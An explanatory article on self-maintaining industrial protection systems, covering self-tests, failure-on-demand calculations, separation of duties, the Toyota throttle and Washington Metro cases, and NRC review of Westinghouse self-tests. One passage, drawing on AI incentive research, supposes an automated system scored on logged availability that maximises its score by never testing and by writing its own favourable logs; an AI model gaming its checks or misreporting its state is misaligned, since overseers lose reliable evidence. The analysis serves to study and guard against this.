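# Conflicts of interest when an automated system maintains the safety devices it guards

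## What does it mean for a protection system to maintain its own safety devices?

A protection system is an automated system that monitors for a hazard, such as an overpressure or a reactor accident, and triggers the devices that prevent or limit it. These safety devices include sensors, logic units, valves, locks and alarms. Most of them sit idle most of the time and can break without anyone noticing, so a maintainer, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, has to test them, repair them and return them to service. For a long time the maintainer was a technician. Protection systems now do part of this work themselves and could do more of it, which raises the problem of how far to trust a system's checks on its own devices.

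### A pressure vessel

A steel vessel that receives gas from a pipeline, for example, can burst if the pressure rises too high. To prevent this, a sensor measures the pressure, and a logic unit closes a shut-off valve on the inlet if the reading passes a limit. Industrial versions are called high integrity pressure protection systems. *HIPPS (High Integrity Pressure Protection System) Implementation in NeqSim*, the Norwegian energy company Equinor's documentation for its simulation software, contrasts them with ordinary relief valves. A relief valve vents gas once the vessel has reached its maximum allowable pressure, while the automated system stops the flow earlier, such as at 90% of that pressure.

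A demand is an occasion when the valve must close to protect the vessel. Demands are rare. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), puts a system in its "low demand" class if its safety function is needed no more than once a year. HSE rates such systems by their probability of failure on demand (PFD), the average chance that a device does not work when needed.

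Failures can go unnoticed because the valve rarely has to act. Suppose corrosion seizes it open in March. Gas flows as usual and the pressure stays normal until December, when the pressure climbs, the logic unit sends the command to close and the valve stays open. The drilling industry's IADC Lexicon defines a hidden failure as one that takes a specific action, such as a periodic test, to identify. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance that an undetected dangerous failure has already happened keeps growing until someone finds and repairs it.

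Other failures can be detected at once. Many sensors report by sending a current of between 4 and 20 milliamps, so a broken wire, which carries no current, produces a reading that no working sensor could give. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), a comparison of reliability models, sorts dangerous failures by whether continuous diagnostics, periodic tests, or only a real demand would reveal them. On the vessel, diagnostics would reveal the broken wire, and a periodic test would reveal the seized valve. A valve that closes smoothly in a quiet test but jams against the full force of a surge might pass every test, so only a real demand would reveal the fault.

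A self-test is a test that a device or system performs on itself. A periodic test is done at set intervals to find hidden failures; process plants call it a proof test and nuclear plants a surveillance test. The two can look alike. In *High-Integrity Pressure Protection System Solution*, the equipment maker Emerson's description of its own product, the logic unit itself can start a partial-stroke test, using electrical pulses of 50 to 100 milliseconds that do not close the valve. This test does not show that the valve will travel the whole way and seal. HSE accepts that partial-stroke tests may lower the probability of failure on demand (PFD), because they raise diagnostic coverage (the share of dangerous failures that self-tests detect), but it does not count them as proof tests.

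Plants also guard against failure with redundancy, meaning more devices than the job needs. Equinor's *HIPPS Safety Logic Implementation* describes a typical arrangement of three pressure sensors, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. One dead sensor therefore cannot prevent a shutdown, and one faulty high reading cannot cause a needless one. The same design lets the maintainer bypass (deliberately and temporarily disable) at most one sensor, usually for testing or repair. Redundancy is vulnerable to common-cause failure. For example, if a technician calibrates all three sensors against the same faulty gauge, they will all share the same error.

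### The duties of maintenance

Maintenance has to be divided into separate duties before deciding who should do it. Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests*, a trade article on safety instrumented functions, describes a test procedure that includes getting permits and notifying people, taking the system out of service and returning it afterward, testing it, documenting the result, and comparing that result with earlier ones. Fault detection, scheduling and repair bring the total to eight duties, and on the vessel, either the protection system or someone else could do each of them.

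| Duty | The protection system does it | Someone else does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect faults | The logic unit flags a sensor that disagrees with the other two | A technician on a walk-round sees rust on the valve stem |
| Set the test date | The logic unit moves the date according to its own fault counts | An engineer fixes a yearly date |
| Take the device out of service | The logic unit bypasses one sensor | A supervisor signs a permit and turns a key |
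| Test | The logic unit moves the valve part of the way | A technician applies a known pressure and watches the valve close |
| Repair | The logic unit corrects a drifting calibration | A fitter replaces the valve |
| Restore | The logic unit cancels the bypass | A technician reconnects the sensor and returns the key |
| Record | The logic unit writes its own test log | A technician notes the state of the valve before touching it |
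| Verify | The logic unit marks the device fit for use | A person who took no part in the work checks it with a separate gauge |

Some of the middle column is ordinary practice. HSE notes that the logic in a protection system may monitor its own signal lines and respond to a fault with an alarm, a trip or, in a voting arrangement, by disabling the faulty sensor. In that last case, the same logic both finds the fault and takes the device out of service. Repair is the hardest duty to automate because someone has to physically replace parts such as valves.

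The duties are also easy to separate. A plant can have the logic unit test the valve every night and still leave it to an engineer to decide whether the results count. For sensors, HSE wants the test procedure to set out both how they go back into service and how someone verifies that they did, which treats restoring and verifying as separate jobs. So the claim that a system "maintains itself" is vague unless it is clear which of the eight duties the system holds. A logic unit that only tests the valve raises little concern, but there is more reason for concern if it also writes the log and then certifies the valve on the basis of that log.

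### How a machine can have a conflict of interest

The term "conflict of interest" can apply to a logic unit, which wants nothing, because the standard definition does not depend on motives. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter from a 2009 report on American medicine, defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement about a primary one. The conflict exists whether or not any influence occurs, so the person in the situation may be blameless. The committee left motives out because outsiders can rarely establish them and a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive. Intrusion is not a concern with a machine, but it is still necessary to judge the situation rather than wait for proof of harm.

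The committee was thinking of doctors, whose secondary interests are money, advancement and favours to friends. A logic unit has none of these, so something else has to serve as its secondary interest, and there are at least three candidates.

Designers often give an automated system a measured objective, and its score may improve when checks are weak. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) formalises this kind of incentive with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows run between decisions, ordinary variables and a utility, the quantity that the best policy maximises on average. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if it can influence its utility by way of that variable. This requires a chain of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. In the paper's example, a program picks posts for a user and is scored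 on clicks. If posts change the user's opinions and opinions change the clicks, the program can raise its score by changing opinions, whatever its designers intended.

Suppose the logic unit on the vessel chooses how often to test the valve, and its score is the share of the year in which the log shows the valve in service. Each test takes the valve out of service for two hours. Monthly tests add up to 24 hours a year, and if one finds the valve seized, a two-day repair brings the total to 72 hours, for a score of 99.2%. With no tests, the score is 100%, even if the valve seized in March and the vessel spent nine months unprotected. More frequent testing adds logged downtime, which lowers the score, so the unit scores highest if it never tests the valve.

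A protection system can have a conflict of interest without scheming. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy, from an instrumental control incentive, which concerns only whether the best policies would gain or lose from control over a variable. A badly chosen score is enough to create this incentive. A logic unit that follows a fixed timetable chooses nothing, so a bad score cannot influence it. The score instead influences whoever sets the timetable, and the conflict of interest is a human one.

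Another candidate is the shared blind spot, which even a fixed test timetable does not prevent. Suppose the logic unit tests the pressure sensor by sending a test signal through its electronics and checking the response. The electronics work, but the narrow pipe joining the sensor to the vessel has blocked, so the sensor is measuring the pressure of a small pocket of trapped gas. Neither the test result nor the sensor reading depends on the current pressure in the vessel, so the self-test passes and the sensor will miss the next demand. HSE asks for end-to-end tests that prove these connecting pipes as well. In its remarks on process control computers, it also warns that identical processors which monitor each other are "extremely vulnerable" to common-cause failure. Calling a blind spot an "interest" stretches the word, but a blind spot, like a bribe, puts the checker in a position where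 a favourable verdict is more likely than the facts warrant.

The last candidate is control of the evidence. Suppose the logic unit sends the command to close and then writes "valve closed" in the test log, with no switch on the valve to confirm that it moved. Anyone who later judges the system by its log can tell only that the command was sent, not whether the valve closed.

Something similar happened in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit opened as designed, then stuck open. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed, and cooling water escaped without the staff knowing. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) lists the lack of a true position indicator among the root causes and notes that a "command to close" signal is not an adequate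 proxy. People operated the plant, and it was not maintaining itself, so the case shows only how a command can be mistaken for its result. But a self-maintaining system that logs its commands as results would repeat that mistake in every test.

### Separation of duties

The usual remedy for such conflicts is separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no single party can both do it and approve it. Offices used it long before computers, for example by having one clerk order goods and someone else approve the payment.

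*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) contains the classic statement in computer security of separation of privilege, one of its eight design principles for controlling access to stored information. The principle holds that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, because different programs, organisations or people can hold the keys, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to defeat the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the observation to Roger Needham, in 1973, and gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

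Twelve years later David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney applied the idea to keeping data accurate rather than secret. According to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, they argued that security research had served the military's need for confidentiality at the expense of integrity, which businesses needed more. Their policy required separation of duties, an audit trail, and well-formed transactions, meaning that users may change data only through procedures that keep it consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does. Their model also bars anyone who certifies a procedure from running it. Applied to a safety valve instead of a ledger, that rule forbids the logic unit to approve its own tests.

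The rule in both papers is meant to prevent fraud and error by one party. It deters fraud partly through fear, because a thief needs an accomplice who might talk. A logic unit doesn't fear exposure, so this protection mostly doesn't apply to automated systems, except where an intruder has taken over one program and still lacks the other's key. The protection against accidents still applies if the two programs don't share the same bugs. Two clerks make different mistakes because they are different people, but a bug that makes one copy of a program turn its key will make the other copy do the same.

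Rules written for human organisations tend to assume this difference. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, grades independence by whether the reviewer is another person, from another team or from another department. Koopman, in *Independence and Safety*, a 2025 essay on robotaxis, considers this grading too trusting, and calls a review independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantive incentive to reach a particular outcome. For a machine, the incentive test covers the bad score, and the competence test, read generously, covers the blind spot. Neither test covers control of the evidence, because an expert, disinterested reviewer can still have nothing to read except the log that the protection system wrote.

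Saltzer and Schroeder saw a version of this difficulty. Some designers had proposed that a reliable record of break-ins could replace stronger protection. Saltzer and Schroeder replied that computer systems rarely rely on this, because a clever attacker can undo the internally stored records of tampering. They offered their design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review but may be fine.

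### The case for self-maintenance

The review might well come out in the system's favour, because the logic unit can test the valve every night, while a technician visits the vessel once a year. According to HSE, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) depends critically on how often tests take place and how well they reveal failures. If the valve seizes in March, a nightly partial-stroke test can find the fault within a day, but a technician who comes in December finds it after nine months.

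People also make errors. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) cautions that overly frequent proof testing raises the likelihood of human error, and advises excluding from the proof test any failure that reveals itself or that diagnostics can detect. HSE typically assumes that an operator who must act on an alarm will fail once in ten demands, or once in a hundred at best. Those figures describe responses to a demand, not maintenance work, but they illustrate that people in a protection system have a failure rate too. A logic unit does not make mistakes from fatigue or skip steps because earlier tests went well.

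Testing also carries risks. *Including test errors in evaluating surveillance test intervals*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory and a university in Valencia, examines two of them at nuclear plants. Tests can trip the plant, causing a shutdown, and they wear out the equipment. A brief pulse that leaves the valve open avoids the shutdown. The machine's advantage is less clear for wear, because a nightly test moves the valve 365 times a year.

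The system can also have more information about the valve than a visitor does. The logic unit can store the time of every stroke, so its records can show that the valve now takes three seconds to move instead of two, while a visitor sees only a single stroke. Giving an outsider access also carries a risk. HSE warns that remote diagnostic systems can set off unexpected operations or alter the settings of safety functions.

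These are strong reasons to have a protection system detect faults and run frequent tests. They are much weaker reasons to rely on it for verification, because repeating a test does not widen what it can find. If one partial stroke cannot show whether the valve seals, repeating it every day for a year will not show it either. The advice to leave self-revealing failures out of the proof test holds only while the self-test itself works, and HSE lists diagnostic functions among the places where inadequate test methods leave failures unrevealed. The self-test therefore needs its own test, which the logic unit that runs it is poorly placed to perform.

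## How many of its own failures can a protection system find?

A self-test can find faults only in the parts it exercises. On the pressure vessel, information travels from the gas through a connecting pipe to the sensor, then to the logic unit and the valve. Each of the usual self-tests covers one stretch of that route. The NRC's *Guidance on Self-Test and Surveillance Test Provisions* (2016), which its staff use to review digital protection systems, lists watchdog timers, memory checks, and monitoring of processors and communication links among the typical self-tests. The NRC adds that computer self-testing works best on random hardware failures, such as a worn-out memory cell. Design mistakes are harder to catch, because an engineer who misunderstood the hazard will probably build the same misunderstanding into the self-test.

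### What the common self-tests cover

A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that restarts the processor if it runs down to zero. Working software keeps resetting the counter, perhaps ten times a second. If the program crashes or gets stuck in a loop, the resets stop and the processor restarts. The timer can detect only that the resets have stopped. A program that compares a pressure reading with the wrong limit, but resets the counter on time, will run for years without being restarted. So will a program in which nine of ten tasks have stopped, if the tenth resets the counter. The code that resets the counter should therefore first check that every task has recently reported.

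A checksum detects corrupted memory. When engineers install the program, they add up its bytes by a fixed rule and store the total. The logic unit repeats the sum as it runs, and a mismatch means that something has changed since installation. This works for the program and its settings, which should stay the same, but not for changing values such as the latest pressure reading. For those, software can keep two copies and compare them, a method called mirroring. Both tests compare stored data only with other stored data, so neither can detect that someone entered a limit of 110 bar for a vessel that needs 90.

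Comparing redundant channels can reveal faults as far out as the sensors. If three sensors read 80, 80 and 62 bar, the logic unit can flag the third and carry on with the other two. With only two sensors, it could tell that one was wrong but not which. A fault stays hidden until it makes the readings disagree, which may take a long time. If the pipe to one sensor is blocked, the gas trapped behind the blockage stays at the vessel's normal pressure, so all three readings agree until the vessel's pressure changes, which may not happen until a surge. If all three sensors share the blocked pipe, their readings will agree even during the surge.

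None of this shows that the logic would order a shutdown at the right moment. To test that, someone has to feed it a false reading and check the response. Technicians at many nuclear plants do this by hand, one channel at a time. Jhee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *State Transition Modeling of Automatic Periodic Surveillance Test Logic*, propose building the test into the logic processor. At set intervals the test logic takes the current reading and adds slightly more than the gap between that reading and the trip limit:

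false reading = current reading + (gap to the limit × exceedance factor)

If the vessel is at 80 bar, the limit is 90 bar and the factor is 1.1, the false reading is 80 + 10 × 1.1 = 91 bar, so the logic should order a shutdown. A tag on the test signal stops that order from reaching any equipment.

Because it uses the same formula, the test can't detect a wrong limit. If the stored limit is wrongly set to 110 bar, the gap is 30 and the false reading is 113, so the logic orders a shutdown as expected and the test passes. The test also starts after the sensor and stops before the valve. When Jhee and colleagues simulated their design, they confirmed that every step of the test sequence occurred, which is evidence that the test runs properly but doesn't show what share of faults it would find.

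The partial-stroke test is the only usual self-test that moves the valve. It can reveal a seized or sluggish valve, but not one that leaks when closed. To find a leak, a technician has to close the valve fully, which interrupts the flow, and check whether pressure builds up on the far side.

Some self-tests check sensors better than this. The NRC mentions a way to calibrate resistance thermometers from the faint electrical noise that every resistor produces. A physical law relates that noise to temperature, so the system gets a second measurement that doesn't depend on the thermometer's old calibration, which few other sensors can provide.

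Self-tests can also fail. A watchdog counter that has stopped counting never restarts anything, which looks the same from the control room as a program that never crashes. The NRC wants periodic tests to verify the self-test functions too. It also wants the gain in detection to outweigh the extra chance of failure from the added code and circuits.

### From failure rate to probability of failure on demand

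Reliability engineers can turn these gaps into a number. Take a single device that suffers dangerous failures at a constant rate λ, none of which any self-test detects. Every T hours a perfect periodic test finds any failure, and a technician repairs it at once. At time t after a test, the chance that the device has already failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while the number is small. The chance therefore climbs in a nearly straight line, from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. A demand can come at any moment, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average height of that line:

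PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Put another way, a failure happens on average halfway through the interval and stays hidden for the other half.

Self-tests shrink the rate. If λ_D is the rate of all dangerous failures and C is the diagnostic coverage, only the share 1 − C stays hidden until the periodic test:

PFD ≈ (1 − C) × λ_D × T/2

Suppose the device has 2 dangerous failures per million hours, or about one every 57 years, and its self-tests cover 90% of them. That leaves 0.2 hidden failures per million hours. With a test once a year, or every 8,760 hours, the PFD is 0.0000002 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.0009. The table gives the result for other assumptions.

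| Diagnostic coverage | Periodic test | PFD | Device fails about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Every year | 0.0009 | 1,100 demands |
| 60% | Every year | 0.0035 | 290 demands |
| None | Every year | 0.009 | 110 demands |
| 90% | None for 15 years | 0.013 | 76 demands |
| 60% | None for 15 years | 0.05 | 20 demands |

When self-test coverage falls from 90% to 60%, the share of failures that stay hidden rises from 10% to 40%, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) quadruples. Dropping the yearly test raises the PFD even more. Over 15 years, a device with good self-tests and no periodic test is less dependable than one with no self-tests and a yearly test by a technician.

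These differences matter to anyone buying or approving equipment. IEC 61508, the main international standard for such systems, sorts them into four safety integrity levels, each covering a tenfold range of PFD. A PFD of 0.0009 falls in level 3, 0.0035 in level 2 and 0.013 in level 1. The standard also restricts how designers arrange the hardware, so a good PFD alone is not enough to qualify for a level. Manufacturers now quote levels for individual products, and HSE wants each quoted level to come with the coverage and test interval it is based on.

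The formula leaves out two things. The periodic test may miss some failures, which then accumulate as if there were no test. And a failure that a self-test detects still leaves the device useless until someone repairs it, which adds C × λ_D × R, where R is the average time from detection to repair. If repairs take 24 hours, this adds only about 0.00004 to the result in the example. HSE warns that where coverage is high, dependability depends heavily on the repair time and on how often the diagnostics run.

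### Why a system cannot measure its own coverage

Every figure in the table depends on coverage, which can't be calculated from the system's own log alone. The log lists the dangerous failures that self-tests detected, but the calculation also requires the number they missed.

Suppose two companies each run 1,000 valves for a year, or 8.76 million valve-hours. The first company's valves have 2 dangerous failures per million hours and 60% coverage, so about 17.5 valves fail and the self-tests detect 10.5 of them. The second company's valves have 1.33 dangerous failures per million hours and 90% coverage, so about 11.7 fail and the self-tests again detect 10.5. Both logs show the same number of failures, but at the yearly test, technicians should find about seven failures the self-tests missed at the first company and about one at the second.

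So a system's self-tests cannot reveal an error in its estimate of its own coverage. A separate periodic test can, and another organisation need not run it. A real demand on the system can also reveal the error, but the protection may then fail when it is needed. Engineers can also plant known faults, called seeded faults, to measure how many a checker finds. A system could plant some in itself, but only of the kinds its designers had thought of.

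A single plant can't learn much about coverage from its own yearly tests either. One valve with the failure rate in the example has about a one in four chance of failing dangerously at least once in 15 years. Distinguishing 90% coverage from 60% requires pooling results from hundreds of devices.

### Toyota's throttle software

Lawsuits over Toyota's electronic throttles produced an unusually detailed list of what one set of self-tests missed. The accelerator pedal in these cars sends an electrical signal to a computer, which opens the throttle. After drivers in the United States reported that their cars had sped up by themselves, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, asked NASA engineers to examine the electronics.

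The results came out in early 2011, in NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) and a parallel NHTSA study. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the investigators identified no electronic cause of dangerous accelerations, and no mechanical cause beyond sticking or trapped pedals. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, declaring that "there is no electronic-based cause", as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control*. Emison (2011), on a law firm's blog, quoted the engineers' caveat that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system".

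Two years later an Oklahoma jury heard a different account, in a case about the crash of a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, an expert witness for the people suing Toyota, had worked with his team on Toyota's source code for about 18 months. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe a main processor that ran 24 tasks. One of them, which he called Task X, calculated how far to open the throttle and also ran all five of the fail-safe modes that should have cut engine power when something went wrong. A separate task moved the throttle to whatever position Task X had last written in memory.

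If Task X stopped running, the throttle could stay where it was, the pedal would do nothing, and the fail-safes would be gone. According to Barr, one flipped bit in the operating system's records could stop a task, and Toyota had not kept a second copy of those records. In one vehicle test with the cruise control set at 68 mph, the car accelerated past 90 mph after the task stopped, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

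The watchdog timer should have caught the death of a task, but the code that reset it ran on a clock interrupt, which keeps firing whether or not the tasks are alive. Barr's team seeded faults by killing the tasks one at a time, and combined the results with a reading of the code. The watchdog responded to one death out of 24. Other mechanisms, including stalling of the engine, responded to eight more, though in four cases only after the driver moved a pedal. The remaining 15 deaths went undetected in at least one test. The diagnostic coverage may differ from 9 in 24, because some tasks may die more often than others and some deaths may be harmless. Still, the results suggest that the fail-safes covered much less than you would expect from their number.

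The car also had a second chip to monitor the main processor. It could respond when Task X died, but only if the driver's use of the brake then changed. A driver who was already braking when the task died had to lift their foot completely off the brake before the chip would act, which few people would do in a runaway car. A Toyota witness testified that the company never received or reviewed the chip's source code.

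Barr and NASA disagree less than the headlines suggest. NASA looked for an electronic cause of the reported accelerations and did not find one. Barr found a single point of failure that the self-tests could miss, and showed its effect by deliberately killing the task. He also argued that NASA wrongly believed the main memory had hardware error correction, and that Toyota had reported 41% use of one critical area of memory when use could reach 94%. If he is right, NASA's engineers, though independent of Toyota, relied on the company for part of their evidence.

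Barr's evidence about the crash itself is weaker. He inferred a software failure from witness accounts, stopping distances and the lack of a mechanical fault, and called it more likely than not. He conceded that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because a restart cleared the problem and the software had kept no record of it. The jury sided with the plaintiffs, but its verdict does not establish that a flipped bit caused the crash. The Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) puts the compensation at $1.5 million for each victim, and Safety Research & Strategies (2013) reports that the case settled before jurors could decide on punitive damages.

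### The Washington Metro collision

According to Barr, Toyota's self-tests missed the failure. On the Washington Metro in 2009, software produced alarms about the failure there for five days, but nine people still died.

Metro divided its track into about 3,000 electrical sections called track circuits. In each one, a transmitter sends a signal through the rails to a receiver. If the signal arrives, a relay rises and the section counts as vacant. A train's wheels divert the signal, so the relay drops and the section counts as occupied. A dead transmitter or a broken wire also stops the signal. Engineers call this design fail-safe because the common failures make an empty section look occupied, which stops the trains behind it.

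The failure near Fort Totten station was the opposite kind, in which an occupied section of track appears vacant. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, traced it to stray pulses from an amplifier. The pulses reached the receiver through the metal equipment racks and imitated the signal from the rails. On 17 June a crew replaced a part of the circuit and raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%. From then on, the section appeared vacant under almost every train that crossed it. An undetected train receives no speed command, so each one began to slow, coasted across and received commands again on the next section. On 22 June one train entered at only about 25 mph and stopped with its whole length inside the faulty section. The system then sent the train behind it a command to proceed at 55 mph.

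A computer in Metro's control centre compared neighbouring sections and looked for impossible patterns, such as a train that disappears from the middle of a line. This was a working version of the comparison test, and the NTSB concluded that it would have raised an alarm each time the faulty section gave a false reading. But the comparison had no effect on the trains, because trackside equipment set their speeds from current readings alone and accepted no corrections from the control centre.

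The alarms depended on people, and there were far too many of them. Each week the computer issued about 5,000 alarms for sections that looked occupied when empty and about 3,000 for sections that looked vacant when occupied, or one every 76 seconds on average. About 100 faulty sections produced most of them. Metro had responded by classing these alarms as minor. If a controller did not acknowledge a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. If a train vanished from the display for 30 seconds, the computer removed it without an alarm, because it generated and deleted more than 1,000 "ghost" trains a week. HSE, by contrast, advises that safety alarms should stay on view while they are active and that operators should never receive more than they can act on.

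Tyson (2010), in the Washington Post, quoted NTSB investigator Ruben Payan as saying that staff ignored the alarms because there were so many. The NTSB did not blame the controllers. It was unclear what they were supposed to do about such an alarm, and the NTSB concluded that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision.

Maintenance staff had a better chance of catching the failure. The crew that replaced the part reported that the track section was flickering between vacant and occupied, and the maintenance desk opened a work order at 6:50 that morning, but nobody acted on it. Managers reviewed a list of incident tickets, and this work order had no ticket. One supervisor told investigators that "the mentality now is move trains," and repairs that affected train movements took priority.

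An earlier work order for the same flickering section, in 2008, had taken 191 days to complete. If the valve in the PFD example took that long to repair after a fault was detected, its PFD with 90% self-test coverage and a yearly test would be about 0.009, the same as with no self-tests. Even a self-test that works perfectly adds nothing to coverage in practice if nobody acts on its alarm.

Human testing also failed at Fort Totten. Technicians check a track circuit by laying a shunt, a piece of metal that imitates a train's wheels, across the rails. On 17 June, a second crew tested the section with one shunt near the transmitter, believing that was all the test required. The section detected the shunt, so the crew assumed the flickering was harmless. When investigators repeated the test after the crash, the section again detected a shunt near the transmitter but not one in the middle.

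Metro had the same failure in 2005 near Rosslyn station, where two drivers had to brake by hand and one stopped about 20 feet short of the train ahead. Metro's engineers then issued a bulletin that required a shunt in the middle of the section, but none of the technicians the NTSB interviewed in 2009 knew the procedure. The engineers also wrote a program to search the stored data for trains that had briefly vanished, and recommended running it every month. Managers said staff were doing this, but the superintendent who looked for records found none. After the collision, the engineers began running the program twice a day.

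## When have nuclear regulators let self-tests replace tests by people?

The NRC has let self-tests replace manual tests in one part of a reactor's protection system, the digital electronics between the sensors and the equipment the system commands. Technicians still calibrate the sensors and check that pumps run and valves move. The NRC also set conditions for relying on self-tests in the electronics, and the hardest to settle was how a plant would know that its self-tests were working.

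Each US reactor licence contains technical specifications, which are binding operating limits and duties. These include surveillance requirements, the periodic tests that staff must carry out. An operator that wants to drop one of these tests has to ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to amend its licence.

Testing also affects how protection systems must be designed. Under IEEE 603, a standard that federal rules make binding on newer plants, a protection system must work despite any single detectable failure combined with every identifiable failure that no test can detect. Designers therefore have to assume that these undetectable failures have already happened. If a plant drops a test and no self-test replaces it, some failures become undetectable, and the design may no longer meet the standard.

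### The rules for counting a self-test

Under the NRC's guidance on self-tests, Branch Technical Position 7-17, automatic and manual tests together should find every detectable failure, so people should test by hand whatever the automatic tests don't cover. If a plant operator wants credit for an automatic test, the NRC expects a way to confirm, while the plant is running, that the test is taking place. Plant staff should also be able to test and calibrate the automatic test equipment, and the automatic test should meet the same requirements as the manual one, including how often it runs.

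Hardware and software that test a protection system should also match the quality of the system they test. The NRC relaxes this rule for self-tests if the test equipment is separated well enough that its failure can't stop the protection from working. Without that separation, a lower-quality test program could block a safety function. For the same reason, designers should keep the connections between test software and protection software simple.

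Applicants may depart from the guidance if they explain how their alternative meets the regulations. The 2016 revision mostly confirmed the technical content of a 2007 version, and NRC staff were still applying the guidance in February 2026.

### The case for dropping manual tests

Westinghouse, which designs reactors and their control equipment, sells a family of digital protection equipment called Common Q. In 2020 it submitted a topical report, WCAP-18461, to the NRC, arguing that the self-tests in Common Q give at least as much assurance as several of the manual tests. A topical report is a general analysis that the NRC reviews once and that individual plants can then cite.

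Whitley (2019), in *Request for License Amendment Regarding Protection and Safety Monitoring System*, had already asked the NRC to reduce testing at Vogtle 3 and 4, two new reactors in Georgia that use the same equipment. The NRC agreed in November 2019.

The best argument for self-tests is again speed, and NRC staff accepted it. In their draft evaluation, reproduced in Westinghouse's *Comments on Draft Safety Evaluation for WCAP-18461* (2020), they call the self-tests "more effective and timelier" than manual tests at finding faults in this equipment.

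Manual tests also reduce protection while they last. Under the licence changes in the NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), staff at the Pennsylvania plant may leave one channel of the main turbine's trip system out of service for up to six hours during a required test. With fewer tests, channels are bypassed less often, and technicians have fewer chances to make a mistake or trip the reactor by accident.

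Westinghouse's announcement, *NRC Approves Elimination of Surveillance Testing for Common Q Platform*, promises lower maintenance costs and claims that utilities can now "fully eliminate surveillance testing" of the system. A company that writes the self-tests and sells the equipment partly by advertising these savings has a financial interest in rating the tests highly, which is a good reason for someone else to review them. The NRC staff's draft was more limited than the announcement suggests.

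### Matching self-tests to failures

Under the method in WCAP-18461, an engineer lists the components that a manual test covers and the ways each can fail, looks for a self-test that would detect each failure, and then judges whether the self-tests are an adequate substitute. If a component has a failure that no self-test detects, the plant keeps the manual test for that component or writes a new one.

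Suppose a yearly manual test on the pressure vessel covers the processor, its memory and the output circuit that commands the valve. A watchdog timer would detect a stopped processor, and a checksum would detect a change in the memory. Nothing in the system would detect an output circuit stuck in the state that holds the valve open. The plant could therefore stop testing the processor and memory by hand but would have to keep testing the output circuit.

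When Westinghouse and the NRC staff applied this method to a typical Common Q system, the result differed from test to test.

| Manual test | What it involves | Outcome in the 2020 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Channel check | An operator compares the readings of redundant channels | Software may do this continuously |
| Channel operational test | A technician injects a signal near the sensor and checks the alarms and trip limits | A plant may drop it if self-tests find every fault it would find |
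| Actuation logic test | A technician applies combinations of inputs and checks the outputs | A plant may drop it for most components but must cover those without a matching self-test |
| Response time test | A technician times the response from the sensor to the final device | A fixed allowance may replace the measurement for the electronics only |
| Channel calibration | A technician adjusts the channel against known values | It stays, from the sensor to the point where its signal becomes a number |
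| Actuation logic output test | A technician checks the path from the logic to the outputs that drive equipment | Westinghouse did not propose to drop it |

A plant can drop part of a test, such as the timing of the electronics in a response time test. Suppose a sensor takes 0.4 seconds to respond and a valve takes 2 seconds to close. Technicians would still measure both times, but they would add a fixed allowance for the electronics, say 0.3 seconds, for a total of 2.7 seconds. The staff accepted this because the electronics normally keep the same response time unless something fails, whereas a valve can slow down gradually as it wears.

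The draft is inconsistent about the output test. The staff wrote in the body that they had not evaluated dropping it, because Westinghouse had not asked them to, but in the conclusion they included it among the tests a plant could drop for certain components.

Westinghouse had proposed to shorten calibration by changing how the technical specifications define it. The staff pointed out that this definition applies to every instrument in the plant, including older ones that don't test themselves. Westinghouse replied that its wording was only an example and that each plant would have to adapt it.

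The method depends on a complete list of failures. The staff noted that Westinghouse's lists were generic and might omit failures possible at a particular plant. They therefore required each plant to compare the lists with its own analysis, find a self-test for any failure the lists omitted, and check that its system included the self-tests the argument relied on.

Engineers can only match self-tests to failures that someone has thought of. A technician who injects a false signal and watches the output can discover a failure nobody anticipated, because the test checks only whether the output is correct. IEEE 603 favors such tests, requiring them to duplicate the safety function as closely as practicable, which a watchdog timer and a checksum don't do. But manual tests can also miss failures, since they try only the signals in the procedure, and only on the day of the test. The staff judged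 that self-tests could cover at least as many failures as manual tests, which is plausible for well-understood electronics but would be harder to show for a new design.

### Who checks the self-tests

According to the NRC's guidance, staff should verify self-tests during periodic tests. Southern Nuclear, which operates Vogtle, argued that this was impossible in a running plant because it would mean creating destructive faults inside the protection system. Westinghouse repeated the argument in its topical report. The NRC staff's objections appear in Westinghouse's *Supplemental Information to WCAP-18461, Revision 1*, a table of comments and replies from April 2020.

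The staff replied that Southern Nuclear had misread the guidance. A plant has to confirm periodically that its self-tests are operating, but it doesn't have to prove that each one would catch its fault. Vogtle had promised these periodic checks, but the topical report left them out.

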